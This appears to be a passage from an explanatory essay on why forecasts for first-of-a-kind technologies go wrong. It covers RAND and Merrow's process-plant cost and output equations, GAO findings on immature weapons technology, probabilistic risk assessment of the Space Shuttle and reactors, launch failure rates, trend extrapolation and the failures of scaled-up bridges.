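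This makes conventional estimates a poor way to choose between technologies. If the estimate for the mostly new plant is 30% below the proven plant's, its final cost under the equation is only 6% lower, or about 70% higher if the new plant is still in development. Managers who pick the lowest estimate will therefore tend to favour the design that engineers know least about.

### How far to trust the equation

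The equation accounts for 83% of the variation in the ratio (R² = 0.83), and 94% of its predictions were within 0.15 of the actual ratio. Both figures probably overstate its accuracy. The researchers tested it on the same plants they had used to fit it, after trying many other variables and keeping those that worked. Many of the 106 estimates were successive estimates of the same plant, so they are not 106 independent tests. Engineers also rated the impurity problems after the plants were finished, when they knew how each project had turned out.

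Merrow and colleagues warned that the equation's weights might not hold for other plants, especially those unlike the sample average, and advised companies to fit a similar equation to their own past projects. They also told evaluators to check whether an estimate already included an allowance for new technology, because applying the equation to such an estimate would count the effect of new technology twice. Horvath's *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (1983) later explained how to score a new plant and apply the results to it.

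The equation gives impossible results for extreme cases. For a plant with 18 process steps and the worst possible score on everything except complexity, it predicts a cost almost 200 times the estimate. With 19 steps, the ratio turns negative. No one would use the equation for such a plant, but even the example plant's PCTNEW of 80 is two standard deviations above the sample average. The equation is therefore least reliable for plants with the most new technology, which most need a correction. Its figure of 2.6 for the example is better evidence that the plant is a high risk than that it will cost 2.6 times the estimate.

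The sample has a gap as well. All 44 plants reached start-up, so projects that their owners abandoned during design or construction are missing.

### Plants that do not work as planned

A first-of-a-kind plant can also produce less than planned after it opens, and a forecast of construction costs leaves this out. Companies normally assumed that a plant would produce 85% to 95% of its design capacity, but of the 43 plants for which RAND had production records, 22 were still below 85% in the second six months after start-up. Nearly a quarter of the 43 were producing half their capacity or less. Owners permanently lowered their expectations for many of these, and most of those owners said they had lost money.

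Merrow and colleagues fitted a second equation, for output in those six months as a percentage of design capacity:

output = 85.77 − 9.69 × NEWSTEPS + 0.33 × BALANCE EQUATIONS − 4.12 × WASTE − 17.91 × SOLIDS

NEWSTEPS is the number of process steps that are new to commercial use. BALANCE EQUATIONS is the percentage of the plant's heat and material flows that engineers could calculate from data on earlier plants instead of from theory. WASTE rates how much trouble waste handling caused during development, from 0 to 5. SOLIDS is 1 if the plant mainly processes solids and 0 if it processes liquids or gases. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation, but it is based on only 43 plants and is open to the same doubts as the cost equation.

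A liquids plant with no new steps, 70% of its flows known from earlier plants and a waste rating of 2 should run at about 101% of capacity. A solids plant with three new steps, 25% of its flows known and the same waste rating should run at 39%. In the raw averages, the nine plants without new steps ran at 94% of capacity, and those with at least one ran at 66%.

The share of money going into new technology was the best measure of newness for predicting cost, and the number of new steps was the best for predicting output. This makes sense because the steps in these plants run in sequence, so a cheap step that fails can stop production as completely as an expensive one. The figures on heat and material flows probably matter for a similar reason. If the first step is new, engineers have to guess what will flow into every later one.

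Low output multiplies the effect of a cost overrun. If a plant costs 1.44 times its estimate and runs at 60% of capacity instead of the planned 90%, the capital cost of each unit it produces is 2.2 times what its owner expected. Merrow and colleagues calculated the oil price a hypothetical shale oil plant would need to earn a 15% return. The price was under $40 a barrel if the plant ran at 85% of capacity, but more than $60 at 50%. If the plant ran at 30% for its first three years, it still needed over $50, even if it ran at 90% after that.

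Poor output can also last much longer than the year RAND measured. Hess (1985), in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities*, found that innovative process plants typically take four or five years to fix their basic performance problems. Early operation can also bring accidents. Later plants of the same design should do better, but only if their designers wait to see how the first one runs. A company that builds several at once may repeat the same mistakes in all of them.

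### Later evidence from industry

Edward Merrow, who led the RAND study, later founded Independent Project Analysis, a consultancy that collects data on its clients' projects. His *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects* (2024) draws on nearly 1,300 projects with some innovation. About half only combined proven steps in new ways, and the rest had at least one step that was new to commercial use.

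On average, each new step raised the cost overrun by 3.1 percentage points. This is far smaller than the RAND figures, but Merrow measured overruns from the final decision to fund the project, when much of the design is complete. RAND's data go back to research and development, where the largest errors occur. A forecaster who applied the 3.1 points to an early estimate would correct it by far too little.

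Companies set aside only slightly more money for surprises, called contingency, when a project uses more new technology. Each new step raised contingency by only 0.3 percentage points, about a tenth of the overrun the step added. Contingency was 8% to 9% of the estimate for most projects and only 11% for the most innovative. Merrow blames company politics more than ignorance, because a large contingency can make a project harder to approve.

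Ignorance was part of the problem in 1981, however. Many companies kept no usable data on their past estimates, or treated each failure as a one-off. Even with perfect records, a company that took an outside view using all its own plants would have been too optimistic about a new kind of plant. Most of the plants a company builds are fairly standard, so its overall record looks much better than that of first-of-a-kind plants.

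In 1981, RAND found that joining proven steps together for the first time had no clear effect on cost and did not help predict output. In the larger, newer database, each such combination raised the cost overrun by 2.7 points, added half a month to start-up and lowered early output by 4.7% of design capacity. Project teams often do not count these combinations as new technology.

Even technology that was new only to the company raised the overrun by 8 points. This qualifies Flyvbjerg's argument that the outside view suits projects in which inexperienced builders use technology that others know well. A forecast for such a project can draw on good comparators and still need correcting if most of the comparators' builders had used the technology before.

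How much each new step lowers output depends heavily on what the plant processes. In the second six months, each new step lowered output by 2.6% of the planned rate for liquids and gases, but by nearly 8% for uniform solids. Plants with three new steps reached only 65% of planned output if they processed uniform solids, and less than half if they processed mixed solids, such as municipal waste or raw ore. RAND's equation subtracts 9.69 points for every new step regardless of the material, so it probably overstates the loss for liquids.

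One of Merrow's cases shows how engineers miss these problems. A company designed a plant to recycle a plastic after the chemistry had worked well in the laboratory on simulated waste. Halfway through the project, it discovered that real waste plastic comes with cigarette butts, dirt and chewing gum, and that its process could not handle one of the contaminants. It had to stop and build a pilot plant, a small working version of the full process. But 30% of the chemical industry's pilot plants that covered a whole process failed to produce the data their designers needed, as did 60% of the cheaper units that tested only some of the steps.

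New technology did not make Merrow's projects finish later than planned, possibly because companies were in a hurry to finish the projects that used it. They authorised extra spending for speed on almost half of the projects with significantly new technology, compared with about 30% of all projects. Finishing on schedule therefore doesn't show that the technology caused no trouble, since the owner may have paid to stay on schedule.

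All of these figures come from the private database of a firm that sells advice on managing such projects, so outsiders cannot check them. The main evidence for them is that they mostly agree in direction with the findings of the RAND study, which published its methods in detail, though Merrow led both.

### Separating newness from poor planning

Projects with new technology also tend to be poorly defined when someone estimates their cost. Merrow and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully separate new technology from poor definition, because engineers cannot plan a site properly for a process they do not yet understand. No estimate in their sample reached full definition while the process was still in research and development.

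In the worked example, the ratio is 0.54 lower for the plant still in development than for the proven plant. The new technology accounts for 0.24 of this drop and the impurities for 0.09. The poorer project definition would have lowered the ratio by 0.08 even with a proven process. The remaining 0.14 is due to development and poor definition together, because poor definition lowers the ratio more when a process is still in development. The whole 0.54 is due to novelty if the new technology also caused the poor definition, but part of it was avoidable if the team merely skipped some planning.

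The later data show the same interaction. Merrow scored the quality of planning before each project's approval and found that each one-point improvement reduced the overrun by about 3 points for standard technology, 6 points for projects with four new steps and 9 points for those with five. Good planning therefore helps most on projects with the most new technology, where it is also hardest to do, so a forecaster cannot apply the same novelty penalty to careful and careless teams.

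### Weapons and spacecraft

Defence agencies rate how new a technology is with technology readiness levels (TRLs), a scale from 1 to 9. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. At level 4, the components work together in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in realistic test conditions, and at level 7 it works in the environment where people will use it. At level 9, the finished system has worked in actual operations.

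The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, normally calls a technology mature at level 7, but accepts level 6 for satellites because testing in space is difficult. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) found that development costs had risen by an average of 4.8% in weapons programmes that began development with mature technology and 34.9% in those that did not. A year later, GAO reported increases of 2.6% and 32.3%.

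The comparison behind this large gap is weak. In 2006 only a tenth of the programmes had started with all their critical technologies mature, which would be about five of the 52 that GAO assessed. Those few may also have been simpler weapons. The second year's figures are not fully independent, because many weapons programmes last a decade or more and so appear in both reports. GAO also compared first estimates with the latest ones when many programmes still had years to run, so their final overruns could have been larger.

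One of the worst cases was a group of missile-warning satellites called Space Based Infrared System High. The Air Force had planned to buy five for about $816 million each in 2006 dollars. By 2006 it planned to buy three, at about $3.4 billion each. Some of the increase per satellite came from spreading development costs over fewer satellites, but the total cost of the programme had also risen to two and a half times the original figure. GAO named late-maturing technology as one of the causes.

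Programmes still start with immature technology, despite two decades of such findings. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), 18 of the 40 programmes that entered a fast-track scheme between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies, some of them only at level 3 or 4. The scheme is for systems that can be ready within five years. The F-15EX fighter, which began with mature technology, reached full-rate production in that time. In GAO's comparison, seven of the eight programmes still on the fast track had technologies that remained immature.

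Readiness levels help a forecaster only if someone applies them. Eleven fast-track programmes started without identifying which technologies were critical. The Army identified the critical technologies for its XM30 combat vehicle only seven years after putting it on the fast track, and then found that several were immature. These programmes would have looked less novel on paper than they were, as projects do when their teams overlook new combinations of old steps.

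### Adding a novelty penalty to a reference class

How much to correct a forecast for new technology depends on how much of it the reference class already contains. The 196 nuclear power projects in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' comparison of project types ran 120% over budget on average. That figure does not separate the first reactors of new designs from repeats of established ones, so it probably includes part of the extra cost of new technology. A forecaster who added the full extra cost would count some of it twice, but adding nothing would probably leave too small a budget for the first reactor of a new design. The average alone is not enough to work out how much too small.

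The RAND equation avoids this problem because it measures each plant's newness separately. A forecaster would start from the sample's average ratio of 0.78 and correct only for the difference between the new plant and the average one. A plant with a PCTNEW of 80 is 51 points above the average, which lowers the ratio to 0.63 if everything else is typical. The budget then rises from 1.28 to 1.59 times the estimate. Few reference classes include enough detail about newness to make this correction.

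### Does newness fatten the tail?

If a novelty penalty raises every outcome by a similar proportion, the tail index stays the same and a larger uplift is enough. If it makes extreme outcomes disproportionately worse, even a sensible increase in the P80 budget would leave out much of the added risk. None of these studies measured a tail index, so we can't tell from them which is right.

The RAND data suggest that costs also become more spread out. The equation's typical error is 0.083 for every plant. An error of that size in either direction puts the final cost of the proven plant in the example between 0.99 and 1.18 times the estimate, and that of the mostly new plant still in development between 2.1 and 3.3 times. But the second range is wider because the calculation divides by a smaller number, and a wider range does not by itself imply a fat tail.

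Merrow and colleagues' measure of accuracy also hides extreme overruns. They divided the estimated cost by the actual cost because the inverse ratio let a few extremely poor estimates dominate the results. This is reasonable for predicting a typical plant, but it gives a fivefold overrun a ratio of 0.2 and a fiftyfold overrun a ratio of 0.02, a difference of only 0.18. An equation could predict these ratios well and still be useless for distinguishing the two overruns. Forty plants would have been too few to measure the tail of the distribution anyway, just as 19 Olympic Games were.

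The closest evidence is about plants that never worked. In Merrow's later data, owners most often abandoned a finished plant when it combined highly innovative technology with mixed solids. New technology therefore seems to make total failure more likely, at least in that kind of plant, though Merrow gives no failure rate.

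## Why new systems fail more often at first than their risk analyses predict

New technology makes plants cost more and run worse than their designers expect, and new systems also tend to have more accidents than their safety analysts expect. For spacecraft and nuclear reactors, engineers usually estimate the chance of an accident with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which adds up the probabilities of the accident scenarios they can identify. This is an inside view of safety. The total omits or understates the risks that analysts have missed, which can be most of the risk when a system is new.

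### How probabilistic risk assessment works

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, describe the usual procedure:

1. List the events that could start an accident, such as a fuel leak.
2. Trace each event forward to find which safeguards would have to fail for it to end in disaster. Each complete path is a scenario.
3. Break each failure down into smaller ones until there are data on how often they happen.
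4. Multiply the probabilities along each scenario, then add up the scenarios.

Suppose fuel leaks on one flight in 100, the detector misses one leak in ten, and a backup valve fails to close one time in 20. If an explosion requires all three failures and they are independent, it will happen on one flight in 20,000. But if the cold that causes the leaks also freezes the valve open every time, it will happen on one flight in 1,000.

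An unknown or underappreciated risk is a way of failing that the analysis omits or rates too low. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, compare the problem to calculating the rate of fatal car crashes without accident statistics, by listing everything drivers could do wrong. The list would leave out quite a lot. They also point out that analysts often prepare a probabilistic risk assessment to show that a system is safe enough, and put less effort into it once the answer looks good enough.

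Everett and Dezfuli propose adding a term for the missing causes. If P_K is the chance of failure from known causes and P_U the chance from unknown ones, and the two are independent, the total is

P_T = P_K + P_U − P_K × P_U

which rearranges to

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

P_K comes from the PRA, and P_T comes from experience with similar systems. Suppose a PRA puts a new rocket's chance of failure at 1 in 500, but 1 in 10 comparable rockets fail on their first flight. P_U is then 9.8%, so the PRA leaves out about 98% of the risk. This result depends almost entirely on P_T, an outside view, so it is only as reliable as the choice of comparable rockets.

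### The Space Shuttle in hindsight

The Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two of those flights killed their crews. In 1986, on the 25th flight, hot gas leaked past the rubber seals (O-rings) of one of Challenger's booster rockets and ruptured the fuel tank. In 2003, foam from Columbia's fuel tank punched a hole in its wing, which let in hot gas when the spacecraft returned to Earth.

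Before Challenger, NASA's managers put the chance of an accident at 1 in 100,000, according to Jones (2021), in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. After it, PRA gave a figure of about 1 in 100. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared estimates from throughout the programme, and a longer version of the paper by Benjamin and colleagues explains how analysts reached them:

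| Year | Method | Chance of losing the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | A similar approach with more use of data | 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | PRA of part of the vehicle and flight | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar PRA, unpublished | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full PRA | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), NASA analyst Hamlin calculated how dangerous the Shuttle's earlier flights had been. Hamlin took the latest probabilistic risk assessment, which drew on 30 years of flights and both accidents, and adjusted it to match the Shuttle's design at a series of milestones. The estimated chance of losing the crew and vehicle was 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 by STS-133, one of the last, as Orr (2015) reports in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*.

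The Space Shuttle's risk changed in steps instead of falling steadily with experience. It barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and then fell by about 40% with the redesign after Challenger. Later, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, to comply with a directive from the workplace safety regulator. More debris then hit the spacecraft, and the risk rose by about 80%.

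*Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper report of NASA's study that put the odds of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen. The second figure matches Hamlin's estimates, but 1 in 9 is higher than Hamlin's 1 in 12 for the first flight. NASA may have revised the number, since the report appeared seven months before Hamlin presented the paper. Hamlin's lower figure makes sense because the first four flights carried ejection seats that might have saved the crew.

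The newspaper's figures and Hamlin's give nearly the same result. With the newspaper's figures, the chance of completing all 25 flights without a loss was about 6% (8/9 to the ninth power, times 0.9 to the sixteenth). With Hamlin's 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 10 for the rest, it was 7%. A risk of 1 in 100 per flight would have made it 78%, and the managers' 1 in 100,000 would have made it 99.98%.

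### How much to trust the retrospective figures

The flight record alone cannot confirm that the early risk was 1 in 10. At the newspaper's odds, the first 25 flights should have produced 2.6 losses on average, and they produced one. The chance of one loss or none was one in four, so the record is consistent with the model. But it is also consistent with any risk from about 1 in 490 to 1 in 6 (a 90% confidence interval), a range that excludes 1 in 100,000 but not 1 in 100. The case for 1 in 10 therefore rests on the model, whose builders knew which parts had failed. Hamlin acknowledges that these risks are easy to see 30 years later.

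Benjamin and colleagues used the same model to estimate how much risk a good PRA would have missed at the time. They replaced the probabilities of a booster failure and a debris strike with present-day values, to represent what analysts might have believed before the two accidents. By this estimate, the actual risk before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed PRA would have found, which implies that the PRA would have given roughly 1 in 50. Before the 87th flight, the actual risk was still about three times what a PRA would have found.

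The factor of five assumes that earlier analysts would have rated the risks from the O-rings and foam as low as later analysts did after NASA had worked on both problems, which may not be true. Engineers already knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the spacecraft, but Benjamin and colleagues say that people underestimated these risks largely because so many earlier flights had succeeded.

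Those successes were some evidence of safety. A run of 24 flights without a loss is about ten times as likely at a risk per flight of 1 in 100 as at 1 in 10, so it was reasonable to become more confident that the risk was closer to 1 in 100. But the run is only 1.3 times as likely at 1 in 100,000 as at 1 in 100, so it gave almost no support to the managers' figure.

The problems on successful flights were better evidence. Both the O-rings and the foam had caused trouble before the accidents, but NASA did not work out what this implied about the risk. Youngblood and Dezfuli recommend investigating every surprise in testing or flight, not just obvious near misses, because a dangerous flaw often causes harmless problems first.

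### First flights of other rockets

The record of other rockets gives a more direct measure of early risk, because they have failed much more often than the Shuttle did. Benjamin and colleagues counted failures to reach orbit for 19 families of launch vehicles that first flew between 1957 and 1998:

| Launches counted | Failures | Launches | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First launch of each system | 5 | 19 | 26% |
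| First five launches of each system that had flown five times | 21 | 75 | 28% |
| All launches to 1999 | 251 | 3,665 | 6.8% |

A forecaster who used the record of all launches would have expected about one failure in 15, but the true rate for a system's first five launches was more than one in four. The overall rate is low because most launches were of mature rockets. One Russian family, Soyuz and Molniya, accounted for 43% of launches, while the first five launches of every system made up only 2%. More data from mature rockets would make the overall rate more precise but no more relevant to a new rocket.

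The right reference class for a new rocket is therefore first flights, not all flights. A first flight and a five-hundredth flight have different risks, even if both rockets use the same fuel and carry the same cargo. Risk varied even within the Shuttle programme, which lost two orbiters in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. Hamlin estimates that the risk on its early flights was six or seven times that.

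Several of these early rockets date from the first years of spaceflight, so they may be too pessimistic a guide to modern ones. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) covers American launches since 1980 by developers with at least five earlier successes. When these developers built new or substantially modified rockets, 15 of the 151 first and second flights failed, or about 1 in 10. Even experienced builders therefore had a much higher failure rate than the roughly 1 in 200 at which Everett and Dezfuli say launch vehicles have levelled off.

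Cross and Vesely also estimated the risk for a hypothetical rocket with more engines than average. They multiplied the early failure rate of each type of part by the number of such parts, then added the results. After that they estimated how the risk would fall if every flight succeeded:

| Successful flights so far | Estimated chance that the next flight fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% (1 in 7) |
| 1 | 7.0% (1 in 14) |
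| 2 | 4.8% (1 in 21) |
| 5 | 2.4% (1 in 41) |
| 10 | 1.3% (1 in 75) |

One success nearly halves the estimate, because the calculation gives the starting figure only about as much weight as one flight. But Benjamin and colleagues found that the actual failure rate took about 40 flights to halve across the Shuttle, Soyuz, Atlas and Delta. The estimate can drop faster because a success makes it more likely that the rocket was reliable all along, even if nobody has improved it. This can be badly misleading, as the Shuttle's risk was still about 1 in 10 after 24 successes.

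For a rocket that reuses proven parts, Cross and Vesely blend the early estimate with the PRA:

p = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × p_ε

p₀ is the PRA's estimate, p_ε is the early-flight estimate, and f runs from 1 for a completely untried design to 0 for a mature one. With a PRA estimate of 1 in 200, an early estimate of 13.4% and an f of 0.5, the chance of failure is 7%. The formula combines the inside and outside views sensibly, but someone has to judge f. A team that overrates its own testing can choose a low f and get a forecast nearly as optimistic as the PRA's.

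### What US launch licences require

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a version of this correction. Anyone seeking a licence to launch a rocket must estimate its chance of failure so that the FAA can judge the danger to the public. Under federal regulations, the estimate for a vehicle with fewer than two flights must account for all previous flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". Once the vehicle has flown twice, the estimate must use the vehicle's own record.

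The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis* (draft guidance, August 2025) explains which circumstances count as similar. Applicants should consider the vehicle's design and flight history, how thoroughly its developer tries to prevent failures, and the developer's experience and safety practices. They can weight each past flight between 0 and 1 by its similarity. A company that launches early and learns from its failures should compare itself with others that do the same, because such companies' first flights fail more often than those of traditional government programmes. Applicants may also use PRA, but only if the results are consistent with the flight record.

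Under the guidance, a substantial change to a rocket, such as the one between the first two versions of SpaceX's Falcon 9, can make its past flights less relevant or even irrelevant. Without this rule, a developer could keep counting an older design's successes as evidence for a new one.

Two flights are very few to start estimating a rocket's failure rate from its own record. A rocket with a 28% chance of failing on each flight would still get through its first two about half the time. The rule requires applicants to use the record in a statistically valid way, so they could not simply claim a failure rate of zero. But forecasters should keep giving weight to the records of other new rockets well after the second flight.

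### Reactor accidents

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first full modern PRA, estimated that an American nuclear power reactor would have a core-melt accident once in every 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for a combined 15,080 years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Benjamin and colleagues put the actual rate at about one every 5,000 years of operation, four times the prediction.

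They attribute two of the three accidents to causes the study left out. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate instruments for diagnosing the problem. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind risk analyses did not yet cover. That leaves Fukushima as the only accident from a known risk. One such accident gives a rate of about 1 in 15,000, which is close to the study's estimate. On this reading, nearly all the error came from scenarios the analysts omitted.

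Three accidents are too few to establish this firmly. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000, there would still have been a 4% chance of three or more in that time. The study covered American reactors, but two of the accidents happened elsewhere, one of them in a Soviet reactor with a very different design. But Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima once because a single event set it off. Counting its three melted reactors separately would raise the rate to about 1 in 3,000.

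Benjamin and colleagues also note that the first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, which implies an early rate of one per 2,000 reactor-years, ten times the predicted rate. This is weak evidence that early operation is more dangerous, since a period chosen because it contains two accidents will always have a high accident rate.

### Margins for unknown and underappreciated risks

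If a PRA tends to omit a predictable share of the risk, analysts can correct for this by multiplying its result. Benjamin and colleagues proposed a set of multipliers for systems that have not yet flown or operated. These express the missing risk as a multiple of the known risk, so analysts must add one before applying them to the PRA's total.

| Multiplier | Type of system | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
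| 1 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with risk no longer falling | Four launch systems after 125 flights |
| About 2 | New system with little new technology, little time pressure, and safety ahead of cost and schedule | Delta |
| About 3 | New technology and at least moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule at least as important as safety | Atlas |
| About 3 | New technology and significant time pressure, but with safety first and open management | Shuttle, if the changes made after Columbia had been in place from the start |
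| About 5 | New technology and significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety and a hierarchical management | Shuttle; reactors |
| Up to 10 | New technology and extreme time pressure, with cost or schedule well ahead of safety and a very hierarchical management | Soyuz and Molniya |

"New technology" in the table includes new combinations of existing technology, designs scaled up beyond what their builders understand, and tightly linked parts that let a fault spread. Dividing responsibility among organisations without enough oversight can also raise the risk. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one organisation worked in metric units and another in imperial ones.

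Suppose a space agency will accept a total risk of 1 in 100 on a new vehicle's first flight. If the vehicle's circumstances resemble those of the early Shuttle, the multiplier is 5, so the PRA must show a risk below 1 in 500. The multipliers apply only to a full PRA that matches experience with similar systems. They would not have corrected the Shuttle managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, since even multiplying it by ten gives only 1 in 10,000.

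The evidence for the exact numbers is thin. Most rows depend on one launch programme, and several factors change together from row to row, so nobody can separate the effect of time pressure from that of new technology. No PRAs existed for the early rockets, so Benjamin and colleagues had to infer the known and missing risks from the pattern of failures. Other methods give quite different early failure rates. Benjamin and colleagues found almost no missing risk for Delta, yet they recommend doubling the estimate for systems like it.

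The data from outside spaceflight are only roughly consistent with the table. In a set of data on aircraft and electrical systems, hydro-mechanical devices had up to 12 times as much risk at first as they did once mature. Army equipment, including helicopters and missiles, had up to six times as much. Benjamin and colleagues halved these figures to six and three to remove the effect of better technology, but they based this adjustment on the Shuttle. Studies of human error suggest that a constant shortage of time can make mistakes five times as likely, which supports the emphasis on schedule pressure.

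Using a multiplier also assumes that known and missing risks rise and fall together. Benjamin and colleagues argue that they often do, because a good safety measure protects against more than one danger. After Columbia, for example, astronauts began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs would also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. But suppose the known risk is 0.2% and the missing risk is four times as large, for a total of 1%. If engineers halve the known risk with a fix that prevents only one scenario, the total falls to 0.9%. A forecaster who multiplied the new PRA's estimate by 5 would get 0.5%.

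Youngblood and Dezfuli regard the PRA's figure as a rough upper limit on how reliable a mature system will be. The system may never become that reliable, because some dangers may be impossible to remove and each change can introduce new ones, as the change in the Shuttle's foam did.

### New systems that did well

The Shuttle and the Ukrainian Zenit rocket had no failures in their first five launches. But if each launch had a 28% chance of failing, about three of the 15 systems with five launches would have had no failures by luck alone. Only these two did, so their success does not show that they avoided the usual early risk.

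Delta's first launch failed, but the rocket still did better than Atlas because its designers had started from an earlier one, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in five of its first ten launches, so many of the problems Delta would otherwise have faced early on had already appeared in that programme.

The Apollo programme is the most striking exception, because its risk estimates were far too pessimistic. Jones reports one early estimate that 30 astronauts would die for every three who returned safely, and a probabilistic risk assessment that put the chance of success below 5%. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers would do "irreparable harm" and stopped the calculations. Three astronauts died in a fire on the ground in 1967, but no one died on the 11 crewed missions that followed.

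Apollo's eleven safe missions are enough to reject a 90% chance of death, but not to show that Apollo was safe. At a risk of 1 in 10 per mission, eleven safe missions in a row would still happen 31% of the time. Jones argues that Apollo's success persuaded NASA that it could do without numerical risk analysis, and that the Shuttle's designers then left out a way for the crew to escape during launch. Nobody can know whether such an analysis would have changed the design, but eleven safe missions were too few to justify giving it up.

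## Why trends break outside the range in which they were measured

Apollo's record would have been a poor guide to the Shuttle even if it had been longer, because the Shuttle was a different vehicle. Any record can mislead a forecaster who extrapolates beyond its range. The forecaster might continue a trend too far into the future, rely on a design at a size nobody has tested, or apply a model to a combination of conditions that has never occurred.

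### Continuing a trend through time

The costs of many technologies fall by a fairly steady percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly forecasts based on such trends become unreliable. They treat the cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

where μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks add up, so a bad year raises the cost in every later year too.

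The forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and continues it for τ years. The error has two sources. The future shocks contribute τK² to its variance. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, and this mistake repeats every year, so it contributes τ²K²/m. Since the forecaster has to estimate K as well, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

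The two terms in the second bracket are equal when τ = m. When a forecast covers more years than its data, its error therefore comes mainly from misjudging the trend rather than from random changes during the forecast period. With three or fewer yearly changes in the data, the expected squared error is infinite.

For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10, or a fall of about 10% a year, and a K of 0.15. With those values, the formula gives these typical errors (root mean square errors in the logarithm, converted to factors):

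| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 past changes | Typical error with 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 20 | 8.3 times | 2.4 times |

The trend implies that panels will cost 37% of today's price in ten years. If the trend is estimated from 33 past changes, one typical error either way gives a range of 21% to 64%. If it is estimated from only five, as many trends in AI are, the range is 12% to 118%, so the price might not fall at all.

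Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, including transistors, beer and many industrial chemicals. At each point in a technology's record, they estimated the trend using only the previous five changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The likely reason is that shocks persist, so an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. A version of the model with persistent shocks matched the errors well, but Farmer and Lafond chose the amount of persistence to fit them, and estimates from the individual cost records were lower.

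Persistence in the yearly shocks matters most for unlikely outcomes. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly cost changes up to 2013 to estimate a chance of about 5% that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. If the shocks were independent, the chance would be between 1% and 2%.

Farmer and Lafond's test probably makes trends look more dependable than they are. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over their full records. One was nuclear power. Its costs rose, and for several decades American experts' cost forecasts were too low by a factor of about three. A forecaster partway through those records would not have known which technologies to drop. Even among the remaining 53, progress tended to be slower than forecast more than 11 years ahead, although few records were long enough to test this.

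Trends based on production have the same problem as trends based on time. A common production-based method assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares this method with one based on time and finds that their errors usually have the same direction and a similar size.

### Enlarging a design

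A structure can become weaker simply by becoming larger. An obelisk twice as big in every dimension weighs eight times as much, but its cross-section is only four times as large, so each square inch of stone carries twice the load. In a 2006 article for the American Institute of Steel Construction, the engineer Henry Petroski recounts Galileo's description of ships and obelisks that broke after builders had carefully scaled them up from smaller ones.

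Engineers know about this effect and allow for it. The dangerous effects are those that nobody calculates any more because they were too small to matter in earlier designs. The best-known example is the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State that twisted apart in a 42-mile-an-hour wind on 7 November 1940.

Wind wrecked several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, and other builders responded with heavy decks, extra cables and stiffening trusses (rigid frameworks along the deck). These worked so well that later engineers forgot their purpose. According to the *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* published by Washington State's transport department, the leading designers of the 1930s blamed the early collapses on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. They saw no danger in making decks lighter and narrower, which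 also saved steel and looked more elegant. Each bridge that stayed up seemed to confirm this view, but it had a larger safety margin against wind than the slimmer bridges that followed.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge had a main span of 2,800 feet, with cables only 39 feet apart. As Structure magazine's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* notes, no earlier bridge had been so narrow for its length. The deck was also light and flexible. When it twisted slightly, the airflow around it changed and twisted it further, and the motion grew until the deck broke. Engineers still disagree about some details, but the official investigators blamed the bridge's excessive flexibility and found that its design met the accepted standards of the time.

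The forensic engineer Sean Brady summarises a 1977 study of 143 structural accidents by the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker. They found that several famous bridges collapsed because a factor that barely mattered in early versions of a design became decisive as engineers enlarged it. The designers had followed accepted methods, but the bridges failed through "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour".

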